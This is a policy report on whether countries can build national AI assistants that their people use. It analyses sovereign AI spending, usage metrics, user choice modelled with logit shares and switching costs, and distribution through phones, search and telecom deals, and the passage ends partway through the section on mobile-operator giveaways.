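# National AI Assistants: Can a Country Build the One Its People Use, and Does Usage Matter More Than Owning a Model?

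## The difference between owning a model, owning an assistant and having users

A national AI assistant is a consumer application like ChatGPT, made and controlled by one country's organisations. Few countries have one that many people use. In the 37 countries covered by the OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, nearly everyone who visits a chatbot's website visits at least one of three American services: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. Governments have put public money into their own AI, mostly data centres and language models. South Korea is about to test whether a state can fund AI that many people use, with a free domestic assistant due on 15 December 2026.

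Some governments hold that a country must have its own model. Their critics answer that what matters is how widely and how well its people use AI, whoever supplies it. The argument often makes little progress because "having AI" can mean holding a model, controlling an application, or having a population that uses one, and a country can have any of these without the other two.

### Models, weights and assistants

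A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to produce text in reply to text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the internet through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run within the limits of the licence. Once a company has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

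A file of model weights is of no use to an ordinary citizen. According to a recital of the EU AI Act, a model becomes an AI system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. An assistant is the finished application. A person who types a question into ChatGPT in a browser sees only the output of a procedure that, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), may involve some processing of the question, one or more language models, some processing of the answer, and possibly other parts.

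A company can offer an assistant without owning the model behind it, and one interface can use several companies' models. Apple's new Siri, presented in June 2026, runs on Google's Gemini models but is not the Gemini assistant (Lovejoy, 2026, *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*). Gulf News' *Apple bets on AI again* describes the deal as Apple outsourcing key iPhone features to Google. Google holds the model weights, while Apple controls the interface where users ask their questions. The research prototype in *LLMartini* (2025) puts several companies' models behind one interface and helps users compare and combine their answers.

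An assistant and the model behind it can also come from different countries. A domestic company can build its assistant on foreign open weights, and a foreign company can build an assistant on a national model if the weights are public.

### What governments pay for

Sovereign AI is a state's effort to control some or all of the AI it depends on. Analysts call the chain of dependence the AI stack, but they divide it into different layers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites five: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) lists infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) also includes minerals, networks and governance, and concludes that almost no country could own the whole stack. This section uses five layers: chips,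 data centres, data, models and applications. None of these lists includes users.

The best record of where the public effort goes is the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The index counts projects with documented government support, an explicit national purpose, and a real investment in infrastructure, models or data. It leaves out the United States and China. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by Pablo Chavez, one of the index's three compilers, uses the January 2026 count of 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, of which 50, or 36 percent, were language models. By June the total had reached 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* puts the model share of that total at 32 percent, against 59 percent for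 infrastructure and 9 percent for data. The model share is falling because 80 percent of the new projects in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure.

These percentages count projects and don't measure spending, so a small adaptation of somebody else's model that meets the $250,000 threshold counts as much as Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion cloud. "National model" is also a generous term. Of the 40 model projects that had disclosed their method by January, Chavez found 17 built from scratch, 19 built on existing open weights and 4 that did both, with Meta's Llama the most common base. CNAS reports that from-scratch models had risen to about 40 percent of model projects by mid-2026 and that all of them lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. South Korea's A.X K1 is well above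 that group, with 519 billion, and anyone in the world can download its weights for free and use them commercially.

More important for this report, the index has no category for assistants and does not count users. If a government buys a commercial assistant for its officials' routine use, the purchase adds nothing to the count, because CNAS excludes off-the-shelf access that does not build domestic capability. That rule is reasonable for an index of capability, but it means a country could rise in the ranking without any change in how its people use AI.

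A model without a mass audience can still be worthwhile. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does so better than Meta's Llama Scout. But the case for a specialised administrative tool does not carry over to a chatbot for a whole population. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), several of whom have worked on state-backed models, warn governments in *Buy versus Build an LLM* that the investment will have limited strategic and economic value if usage stays low.

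### Four aims and four positions

Each organisation has its own way of classifying why governments want a model, an assistant or users, but four motives are relevant to assistants: economic benefit, continuity of supply, legal control of data, and influence over what citizens are told. These are reasons to focus on different layers, and a policy that serves one motive may do nothing for another.

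A country can benefit economically from AI in two ways. The first is through firms that earn profits and employ people by building and selling AI, which requires the country to own something that sells. Tanner and colleagues describe the fear of ceding these industries to others and becoming mere "consumers". The second is through businesses, schools and offices that work better with AI, which seems to require only that people use a good assistant.

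Continuity of supply seems to require weights inside the country, enough chips to run them, and an application people can use. Lu and colleagues point out that a foreign vendor may change its prices, alter the system or suspend the service without warning, and in June 2026 a foreign supplier did cut off access. Continuity does not obviously require a model trained at home. CNAS observes that most countries understand sovereignty over models as the ability to run, modify and govern one domestically. Open weights from abroad would be enough for that, since nobody can take them back.

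Legal control of data depends on who operates the service and where. Chatham House describes middle powers' worry about the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data. A data centre on home soil therefore offers limited protection if an American company runs it. Where the model was developed hardly matters here, because a domestic operator can run a foreign model on its own machines without sending data abroad. A country seeking legal control of its data would focus on the data-centre and application layers.

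A government that owns a model can use it to influence only the people who use its assistant, unless it regulates every assistant. Lu and colleagues argue that language models shape how issues are framed and which conclusions seem reasonable, so a government that relies on someone else's model may cede control over topics such as history and national identity. Some efforts to keep that control aim at better representation. Singapore, for example, backed its SEA-LION models partly to avoid what Tanner and colleagues quote as a "West Coast American bias". Tanner and colleagues also warn of a harsher form, in which talk of sovereignty provides cover for censorship and surveillance.

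Four positions on what to do follow from different weightings of these aims.

1. Build a domestic assistant on domestic models. South Korea's government holds this position and is acting on it.
2. Spread the best assistant available, whoever makes it. The Tony Blair Institute argues for something close to this: Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, put access to frontier systems and wide adoption ahead of owning them. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) urges smaller countries to back applications and diffusion, meaning the spread of a technology through an economy, and TechRadar reports an analyst's case for vouchers over national models.
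3. Own a fallback and use foreign systems day to day. A fallback is a model or assistant kept ready in case the main supplier fails. Stanford HAI accepts limited domestic computing capacity for this purpose, and Song and colleagues want fallback options for critical services too, so the line between this position and the second is thin.
4. Bind every assistant to national speech rules. This is China's position. Tanner and colleagues describe Chinese models as designed to adhere to "core socialist" values, and note that foreign firms often struggle to release models there.

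### Counting the users

To test any of this, one has to know how many people use what, and the numbers are worse than they look.

The usual headline figure is monthly active users (MAU), the number of people who open a service at least once in a month. Someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who works in the application all day. Companies also choose their own period. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026, while the analytics firm Sensor Tower, as cited by The American Bazaar, puts ChatGPT at more than 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini at 662 million and Claude at 245 million. The figure is even less reliable for services built into other products. Meta claims a billion monthly users for Meta AI, which it has built into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, but Epoch AI, in *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), questions how many of them meant to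 use it.

A service's market share is its portion of some total, so it depends on which total is used. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, acknowledges in *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* that which service appears to lead depends on the measure. The differences between measures are easy to see when Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), which estimates mobile app use, is compared with Epoch AI's poll and the web figures in Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026).

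| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of web visits to the seven largest chatbots, worldwide | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | Momentic, from Similarweb estimates |
| Share of daily users of the top seven chatbot apps, worldwide | February 2026 | 57% | 25% | Apptopia |
| Share of daily users of the top seven chatbot apps, United States | February 2026 | 42% | 25% | Apptopia |
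| Registered US voters who had used the service in the past week | Late 2025 | 35% | 24% | Epoch AI |

Different measures of usage can even move in opposite directions. OpenAI's weekly users rose from nearly 800 million in August 2025 to 900 million in February 2026. Over the same months, Apptopia reported that ChatGPT's share of daily app users worldwide fell from 73 to 57 percent, and that its number of daily users fell for three months in a row. Both may be right, if more people used ChatGPT at least once a week but fewer used it each day. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's app share dropped from 69.1 to 45.3 percent in a year, but that doesn't show that a third of its users left.

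Web traffic data misses people who use only the app. Epoch AI found that ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5 times in the year to November 2025 while its weekly users roughly tripled, and suspects a shift to the app. Surveys include app users but rely on what people remember and on what they think counts as AI. The OECD compares three estimates for 2025, which are surprisingly close given how much their definitions differ: 27 percent of the population from web traffic, 30 percent from Microsoft's own usage data, and just under 33 percent from the survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The survey counts anyone aged 16 to 74 who used generative AI at least once in three months, and some respondents may include the AI summaries above Google's search results. Microsoft uses a six-month window and has to assume its market share in each country. The web estimate is a monthly average over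 the whole population, including children.

User totals for rival assistants overlap because some people use more than one, a practice called multi-homing. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found that 82.4 percent of 170 active users had used two or more assistants in the past six months, with an average of 2.83. *LLMartini* reports 93 percent using two or more models. Neither figure describes the general public. Awan and colleagues recruited largely through technology forums on Reddit, and four in five of their respondents used AI daily. But even if the rate were much lower, adding the totals would count some people more than once. Sensor Tower's three totals add up to about two billion, so the number of separate people must be smaller, by an amount that nobody outside the companies knows.

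For a national assistant, the most important fault of monthly user counts is that they don't show whether people have switched to it. Ten million monthly users could mean ten million people who have left ChatGPT, or ten million who tried the domestic service once and went back. Time spent in each application would help to separate the two cases. Epoch AI put it at 17 minutes a day for ChatGPT users in November 2025 and about 11 for Gemini users. The OECD's series would not help, because it counts only visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on the ground that users of any other chatbot almost always use one of those as well. If people switched entirely to a domestic assistant, that series would show the country's AI use falling.

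## How people choose an AI assistant

In most countries, a new national assistant has to win over people who already use a foreign one. How hard that is depends on how much trouble it is to switch and on why people stay with the foreign assistant. They may stay because it gives better answers, is free, or has a long record of their past conversations, or they may stay out of habit.

### The market a newcomer enters

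Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) used Similarweb's traffic estimates to track visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese assistants. Their report for the American research organisation RAND, *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, shows monthly visits rising from 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025. American assistants received about 93 percent of the August visits. Assistants from all countries other than the United States and China together accounted for 0.15 percent of traffic. The data leave out phone apps, so they could understate the use of a national assistant that people use mainly on their phones, but its actual use would have to be much higher to change the overall result.

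Since then, ChatGPT has accounted for less of the American lead. Its share of assistant users across web and apps fell below half for the first time in March 2026, according to *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), a summary of Sensor Tower's research. For the end of May, Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 46.4 percent, Gemini at 27.7 percent and Claude at 10.3 percent. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) still cited the ChatGPT figure in December.

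These percentages must be shares of the sum of all the assistants' monthly user counts, because dividing each count that The American Bazaar took from Sensor Tower by the matching share gives about 2.4 billion every time. That sum counts a person once for each assistant they use, so ChatGPT's share could fall below half without anybody leaving. Its monthly app users grew by 62 percent in a year, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

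Newer figures are more favorable to ChatGPT. OpenAI now cites about 1.2 billion weekly users, and Google said in August that Gemini had passed a billion monthly users. In Momentic's series, ChatGPT's share of web visits hit a low of 53.7 percent in May and has been above 56 percent since September. Its lead is much larger in sessions than in number of users. *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that estimate for September, counting web and app sessions across six assistants, and puts every rival below 10 percent. The most likely explanation is that many people have installed a second assistant but still open ChatGPT far more often.

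### Why a small lead produces a lopsided market

Economists often describe a choice among rival products with the logit model, which Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. Each option has a utility, u, a single number for how attractive it is to people on average once quality, price, habit and everything else are taken together. Each person also has private reasons for preferring one option to another, which enter the model as random variation, and picks whichever option comes out highest. The share of people who pick option i is then

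share of i = exp(u_i) / (exp(u_1) + exp(u_2) + … + exp(u_n))

where exp(u) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power u.

If two assistants have equal utility, each gets half the users. If one has an advantage of 1, its share is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 73 percent, and the other gets 27 percent. An advantage of 2 gives a split of about 88 to 12, and an advantage of 3 gives about 95 to 5. An advantage of 1 is smaller than the ordinary variation in taste between people, since the random part of taste has a standard deviation of about 1.28 in the same units, but it still gives the better assistant almost three times as many users.

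Utility is measured relative to how much people's tastes vary, so the same difference in quality counts for more when the products are otherwise alike. If two free assistants answer the same questions in much the same way, people have few personal reasons to prefer the worse one, and a modest difference in quality that everybody notices can be worth 2 or 3 units of utility.

The model also gives a rough estimate of the share of visits a newcomer could expect. In Germany, ChatGPT had 62.6 percent of web visits to the seven assistants that Momentic tracked in September 2026. If ChatGPT's utility is set at 0, its exp(u) is 1 and the total for all seven is 1 / 0.626, or about 1.6. A new assistant adds its own exp(u) to that total.

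| Newcomer's utility compared with ChatGPT's | exp(u) | Newcomer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.000 | 38% |
| 1 lower | 0.368 | 19% |
| 2 lower | 0.135 | 8% |
| 3 lower | 0.050 | 3% |

The newcomer gains about five points of share by moving from 3 units behind to 2, but about twenty by moving from 1 unit behind to level. A government that pays to turn a poor assistant into a mediocre one should therefore expect few extra users for its money.

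One can also use the formula in reverse to estimate utilities from market shares. Based on worldwide web visits in October, ChatGPT's utility was about 0.8 higher than Gemini's and 2.8 higher than DeepSeek's. These gaps don't measure quality, because Gemini's share varied widely between countries even though the product was the same. In September it took 12.5 percent of visits in Australia and 44.8 percent in Italy, where it was ahead of ChatGPT.

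### Quality, language and trust

National assistants usually start behind on answer quality, since most national models trail the frontier. Wang and Siler-Evans suspect that weaker models kept Chinese assistants out of foreign markets until DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025. They suspect this because they concluded that prices, languages and diplomacy did not explain which assistants people used, and because the Chinese share rose in all 135 countries once DeepSeek had narrowed the performance gap. This evidence is suggestive, but they concede that what drives users' choices remains an open question.

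Past a certain level, differences in quality no longer seem to determine which assistants are most popular. Awan and colleagues asked their respondents, mostly frequent users, to rate the assistants they used out of five. Claude scored 3.80, ChatGPT and DeepSeek each scored 3.78, and Gemini scored 3.51 despite having the second-largest audience in the world. A national assistant may therefore need only a model good enough that ordinary users don't notice a difference from the best, though that standard rises with every foreign release. A more worrying result is that Llama, the usual base for adapted national models, scored 2.95, the only score below the midpoint of the scale. However, only 21 people rated it, and most used it through other companies' interfaces, so the low score may reflect the application as much as the model.

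A national assistant is most likely to start ahead in its skill with the user's own language. How far ahead is hard to say, because Wang and Siler-Evans could only count the languages that companies claim to support and knew of no standard measure of how well the models handle them. In July 2025, the claimed totals were 111 languages for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 119 for Alibaba's Qwen3.

A domestic assistant's head start can disappear quickly. DeepSeek's models at first supported only Chinese and English, but by the third version the company claimed more than 100 languages. Baidu's ERNIE went from four languages in 2023 to 22 in 2025. A long list of supported languages doesn't seem to win users, though. Anthropic claimed only 15 for Claude Opus 4, and in the fifteen months after that, Claude's share of worldwide web visits rose from 1.7 to 11.7 percent. A domestic lead should last longest in small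 languages, dialects, and knowledge of local law and offices, because foreign companies have the least to gain from catching up there.

Trust could help or hurt a national assistant. In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 American adults, 71 percent agreed that AI would make their personal data less secure (The Next Web, 2026). A domestic operator under domestic law can reassure people who worry about a foreign company, but not those who worry about their own government. Large majorities in the same survey lacked confidence in both the government and the companies. Trust may favor a national assistant more in countries where people trust public institutions more than Americans do.

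Politics seems to affect which foreign assistant people accept. After R1, the Chinese share grew most in developing countries and countries close to China, and least among allies and partners of the United States. The pattern is loose, though, since a country's income per head had a correlation of −0.25 with its Chinese share and explained about 6 percent of the variation between countries. Some users also leave an assistant over its maker's conduct, as Americans did with ChatGPT in early 2026.

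### Habit, memory and other people's advice

Habit makes it harder for any new assistant to win users. Of the 139 ChatGPT users who rated it for Awan and colleagues, the 100 who had started with ChatGPT gave it an average of 4.16 out of five, while the 39 who had first used something else gave it 2.82. Awan and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, meaning that people judge later products against the first one they got used to. Selection could also explain some of the gap, because people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it have often switched to another assistant and no longer rate it. But few people seem to adopt ChatGPT later and make it their favourite. Only 12 of the 139 had switched to it from another main assistant, compared with 14 of Claude's 45 users.

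People who don't use an assistant yet have no habit to break. They made up about half of American adults in February 2026, and about two-thirds or more of the population in the countries covered by the OECD's estimates for 2025. A national assistant that reached them first would have the advantage of habit that ChatGPT has now. But they are probably also the hardest people to interest, since they haven't taken up the free assistants that already exist.

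Stored memory is a stronger form of habit, because the assistant becomes more useful to a person the longer they use it. The evidence for this is thin. In *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed ten people aged 23 to 29 who used several assistants, collecting four days of diaries and then interviewing them. Four of the ten sometimes stayed with a familiar assistant because explaining themselves to another one seemed more trouble than any improvement was worth. One of them, a wildlife photographer, kept using Gemini for a birdwatching hobby because Gemini already had information about it, and thought it might take a whole day to get Claude to the same point.

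*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that an assistant becomes harder to leave as a user builds up years of personal history with it, and that the difficulty is emotional as well as practical when that history includes intimate matters. It predicts that leading companies will keep a growing share of consumers' conversations this way, but less so where people have strong rights to take their data with them and common formats to move it in. Nobody has tested this prediction on a population.

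A new national assistant starts with no memories of its users, so it begins behind established rivals, and the gap grows each year. It would also gain more than those rivals if people could move their history. Pyo and colleagues propose a portable "task card" that carries a user's goals, constraints and earlier results from one model to another. The card would move a task rather than a whole history, but the principle is the same. If a government wants people to try a domestic assistant, requiring every company to export its users' memories in a usable form might do more than another round of model training, and would cost much less.

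Friends matter less in choosing an assistant than in choosing a messaging service, because people don't need to use the same assistant as their friends. A newcomer can therefore attract users one at a time. Friends still influence the choice through recommendations. Among respondents to Awan and colleagues' survey, word of mouth was the strongest reason for choosing DeepSeek, scoring 4.02 out of five, higher than anything about the product. Four of the ten diary-keepers had tried a model because somebody recommended it, and two more followed expert opinions. A national assistant is also at a disadvantage here because it starts with few users to recommend it, but DeepSeek overcame that disadvantage within weeks.

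Employers are a more promising route. About 9 percent of the ChatGPT users in the same survey were on a team or enterprise plan, which an employer typically pays for. The state is often a country's largest employer and can choose the assistant its staff use at work. They might not use it at home, though, since three of the ten diary-keepers used their main assistant only for work.

### What free means for a newcomer

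Price is the one factor on which a free national assistant starts level with the leading products, which already cost most people nothing. It therefore can't make up for being slightly worse by charging less, as a newcomer in most markets can. About 98 percent of ChatGPT's users were on the free tier when Wang and Siler-Evans wrote, and every major assistant they examined had a free version. Chinese companies were selling developers access to their models at one-sixth to one-quarter of American prices, but this seems to have had little effect on the public, who never saw those prices.

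For years, investors mostly paid for AI assistants. Projections had OpenAI losing between $5 billion and $8 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, and Anthropic expected to lose about $3 billion in 2025. Chinese companies rely heavily on state support. Advertising is now another source of money. ChatGPT began testing adverts in early 2026, and Huang reports that the number shown rose more than sevenfold between March and May.

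A government that enters this market has to match the subsidy for as long as the foreign companies keep it up. Suppose a user asks ten questions a day, each with 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) of input and 500 of output. That is 600,000 tokens in and 150,000 out over thirty days. At Momentic's list prices, this costs about 14 cents a month on a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and $5.40 on the much more capable Claude Opus 5.5. Ten million such users would cost about $16 million a year on the small model and about $650 million on the large one. These figures are based on what developers pay, not what it costs a company to run its own model, and a domestic operator with fewer users and less efficient machines might pay more or less than either. A state can run a free assistant cheaply, but running one as good as the best that people can get elsewhere is expensive, and the foreign companies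 can spread the cost of building their models over hundreds of millions of users.

An assistant funded from taxes could do without adverts, which make a free product slightly worse. It could also set looser limits for free users, since 15 of the 170 complaints that Awan and colleagues collected were about usage caps. Another option is to offer free the features that competitors charge for. Asked about a 25 percent price rise, fewer than half of the 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would keep their plan, and a fifth said they would switch to a competitor. But paying users are a small minority of the general population, and in this survey they were hardly more satisfied than people on the free version (3.87 against 3.72, a difference that could easily be chance), so free premium features may not make people like an assistant much more.

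A new assistant also has to be noticed. According to Huang, OpenAI and Anthropic each raised their advertising spending in the United States by at least 800 percent in the year to early 2026.

### Where the model breaks down

The logit formula assumes that each person chooses one option, but people often use several chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) lists the share of American adults who said they used each of seven services: 44 percent for ChatGPT, 24 for Gemini, 17 for Microsoft's Copilot, 14 for Meta AI, 8 for Grok, 6 for Claude and 3 for Character.ai. These figures add up to 116 percent, but only 49 percent of adults used any chatbot, so the average user used about 2.4 of them. The average among the enthusiasts whom Awan and colleagues surveyed was not much higher, so multi-homing is not limited to people who post on technology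 forums. Pew asked whether people "ever use" a service, so its figures will include some who hardly do.

In a logit model where each person chooses one assistant, a rise in one assistant's share comes out of the others' shares in proportion to their size. DeepSeek's arrival didn't follow this pattern. Monthly visits to Chinese assistants rose from 136 million in December 2024 to 763 million in February 2025, and their share of the world total rose from 3 to 13 percent. Yet Wang and Siler-Evans found that visits to American assistants and to DeepSeek's Chinese rivals kept growing. People added DeepSeek to what they already used, or tried an assistant for the first time. Something similar happened when ChatGPT arrived. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT's shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* (2026) puts the overlap between ChatGPT's users and Google's at 95 percent.

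The formula works better when applied to each question rather than each person, because someone with three assistants on their phone chooses among them each time, and utility depends on the task. All ten people in the diary study had a main assistant for frequent, important work and used others to check an answer, polish a text or do something specialised. One of them moved drafts from ChatGPT to Claude because Claude was better at style. All ten used Gemini and nine used ChatGPT. The study took place at KAIST, a South Korean university, but only one participant, a software developer, listed a domestic model, Samsung's Gauss.

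Time spent is a fair guide to which assistant is a person's main one. Huang cites Sensor Tower figures of about 215 minutes a month for the average ChatGPT user, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Epoch AI's figure of 17 minutes a day for ChatGPT comes to more than 500 minutes a month, so the two sources must be averaging over different groups of users. In the first quarter of 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek took nearly 90 percent of all time spent in assistant apps, which left very little for a fourth or fifth app, even though people have plenty of room for one on their phones.

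It is less clear how loyal people are to their main assistant. ChatGPT's web market share fell by about 24 percentage points in the nine months to May 2026, mostly to Gemini, which benefits from its place in Android phones and Google's other services, and to Claude. But ChatGPT's own web traffic hardly changed while its rivals grew, staying between 5.35 and 6.17 billion visits a month in the sixteen months to October.

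Data on developers suggest a more selective kind of loyalty. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, followed groups of users who joined in the same month. Most groups shrank as newer models came out. A few, which the study calls foundational cohorts, stayed. The proposed explanation is that a particular model was the first to do their job well enough, so they had little reason to switch. Some groups of DeepSeek users shrank and then grew again as people came back. Developers are choosing a component for their software, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how consumers choose an assistant. But if the explanation holds for consumers, a national assistant would keep the people for whom it was the first to do a particular task well, such as filling in a tax form in a minority language, while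 others would probably come and go.

### Whether low switching costs help

A small extension of the logit model shows how easy switching affects a newcomer. Suppose people choose between a foreign assistant and a domestic one that is 2 units less attractive, as a national assistant well behind the frontier might be. Suppose also that they reconsider their main assistant once a month, and that switching lowers their utility by a fixed amount because they lose the old assistant's stored memories, have to form new habits and go to some trouble.

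| Domestic assistant 2 units behind | No cost of switching | Switching costs 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign assistant's users who move to it each month | 12% | 2% |
| Its own users who stay each month | 12% | 50% |
| Its share in the long run | 12% | 3% |

The second row shows why a government might fear low switching costs. If it persuaded the whole population to start using its assistant at once, through advertising or a giveaway, 88 percent would leave within a month if they could switch freely (first column), but only half would leave with a switching cost of 2 (second column). This advantage is short-lived. With a switching cost of 2, the domestic share would be 50 percent after one month, 26 after two, 14 after three and 9 after four, which is below the 12 percent it would have if people could switch freely. Those who leave hardly ever come back, because the switching cost also applies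 to leaving the foreign assistant.

Easy switching therefore helps a national assistant on balance, even a weak one, because friction protects whoever already has the users, and that is almost always a foreign company. If the national assistant were as good as the foreign one, easy switching would give it half the market at once in this example, whereas with a switching cost of 2 only 12 percent of the foreign assistant's users would move in the first month. But easy switching also means the government could not buy an audience once and keep it. It would have to keep spending to hold its users every month, against companies whose better models are also free.

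In practice, the two columns apply to different decisions. Installing another free assistant takes almost no effort, and people who already use two or three will readily try a domestic one. Replacing the main assistant is harder, and assistants' memory of their users is making it harder still. A national assistant can therefore most easily become many people's second or third choice, which may be enough for a fallback and will make its monthly user count look impressive. To become the one people open first, it must either be clearly better at something they do every day or reach them before the foreign assistant does.

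## How an assistant reaches a whole population

Most people will never look for a national assistant, so it has to reach them through their phones, search engines, messaging apps, phone contracts, workplaces or schools. Foreign companies own several of these channels and use them to promote their own assistants.

### Phones, app stores and search engines

Nearly every smartphone runs either Google's Android or Apple's iOS, so these two companies have the most say over which assistant opens when someone holds down a button. Listing an assistant in their app stores is cheap, but it only reaches people who are already looking for one. Apple charges developers $99 a year and Google charges $25 once, and a free assistant owes no commission on subscriptions.

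Getting an assistant preinstalled on phones costs more. Perplexity, an American company that makes a search-based assistant, agreed with Motorola in April 2025 to put its app on millions of new phones. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, buyers of some models also got three months of the paid version.

The search market is harder to enter, because Google has about 90 percent of it worldwide and uses its search page to promote its own AI. AI Mode, Google's conversational version of Search, had over a billion monthly users by July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. A rival could try to become a browser's default search engine, but Google spends $26 billion a year to hold that position on browsers and Android devices, more than seven times the cost of Abu Dhabi's government cloud.

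Governments can intervene through competition law or rules on what must be preinstalled on phones. Whether that would help a national assistant depends on how much being the default increases its use.

### What happened when people tried another search engine

The best evidence comes from web search. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited 2,354 American desktop users and recorded their searches through a browser extension until two months after the first survey. At the start, 96 percent used Google for most searches. The researchers then randomly assigned people to a control group or one of three treatments.

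The first treatment group only had to choose a default search engine and got help setting it up. Just 1.2 percent of the Google users chose Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Among the few who already used Bing, 14 percent switched to Google.

The second group was offered money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks and then choose again without payment. Of the Google users offered $10, 58 percent switched, and 33 percent of those kept Bing afterwards. So about 19 in 100 people who got the offer kept Bing, compared with about one in 100 who only had to choose. Two weeks of using Bing made the difference. Of those who kept it, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it.

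The third group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, after which nobody reminded them to change it back. Of the Google users in this group, 81 percent accepted. Bing's share among them was 66 percent after a week, 60 percent after two weeks and 46 percent after two months. Of the people who stayed with Bing, 38 percent said they preferred it, while 42 percent had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered to.

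Allcott and colleagues estimate from these results that the effort of switching hardly matters in search, but that about a third of users give no thought to which engine they are using. Many users have weak preferences. A $1 payment raised Bing's share among Google users to 31 percent for two weeks, but even $25 raised it only to 74 percent.

A trial can change people's minds at a modest price, which is encouraging for a national assistant. The $10 offer cost about $30 for each person who stayed with Bing by choice. But the participants were survey-takers used to small payments, so the general public might want more than $10.

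Defaults are also weaker for assistants than for search engines. People type a search into whatever box the browser provides, but most ChatGPT users open it deliberately, so fewer of them would switch to another assistant just because it was the default. Stored memories make an assistant harder to leave than a search engine.

The effect of quality is harder to judge. The researchers made Bing worse for some users by reversing the order of its results. These users noticed and rated it lower, but its share fell by only about 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance, though the true drop could have been as large as 9. A national assistant that is nearly as good as ChatGPT may therefore suffer more from a reputation for being second-rate than from its actual faults. One that is far behind would not benefit as much from a trial, because people would find that its reputation was deserved.

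### How far distribution explains Gemini's growth

Google can get people to try its assistant without paying them. Gemini comes with many new Android phones, where it has been replacing the older Google Assistant, and is also in Gmail, Google Docs and the Chrome browser. Anyone with a Google account can use it without signing up again.

The Gemini app has grown very quickly. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports Alphabet's figures for October, which imply about 650 million monthly users a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* reports growth from 950 million on 22 July 2026 to more than a billion by 11 August. Some of these people may have opened Gemini by accident, and Sensor Tower's estimate this year was far lower. But Google also reported in July that daily users had tripled in a year, and people don't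 open an assistant by accident every day.

Distribution alone can't explain Gemini's growth in late 2025, because Google had been putting it on Android phones since 2024. ICAI's *Gemini's monthly active user base grew 5 × faster than ChatGPT* cites Sensor Tower figures showing that Gemini's monthly users grew 30 percent between August and November 2025, while ChatGPT's grew about 6 percent. Google's image generator, nicknamed Nano Banana, was a hit in those months. People probably tried Gemini for the pictures, found it already on their phones and kept using it.

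Other companies have had less success with similar advantages. Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows and Meta builds Meta AI into its messaging apps, but in Pew's survey far fewer Americans had used either one than had used ChatGPT, even though OpenAI has no operating system or messaging app.

India is a stronger test of Google's advantage, because the great majority of phones there run Android. While the free offers described below were still new, Vengattil's Reuters report *Sensor Tower* put ChatGPT at 73 million daily users in India and Gemini at 17 million. Being well known helped ChatGPT more than being preinstalled helped Gemini.

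### Free assistants with a phone contract

Mobile operators have a billing relationship with nearly every adult, and they need extras that make one contract look better than another. An AI company that makes a deal with an operator can put its assistant in front of millions of people at once. Governments have some power over this route because they license the operators.

India has had the largest giveaways. In July 2025, Airtel, the country's second-largest telecom operator, offered all 360 million of its subscribers a free year of Perplexity Pro, which normally costs $200. At that price, the offer would have been worth $72 billion. No start-up could afford that, so Perplexity must have expected many subscribers never to claim it and those who did to cost it far less than $200 each. BusinessGhana's *Perplexity sees India as a shortcut in its race against OpenAI* reports that the deal was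 exclusive and that Perplexity had partnerships with more than 25 operators worldwide.

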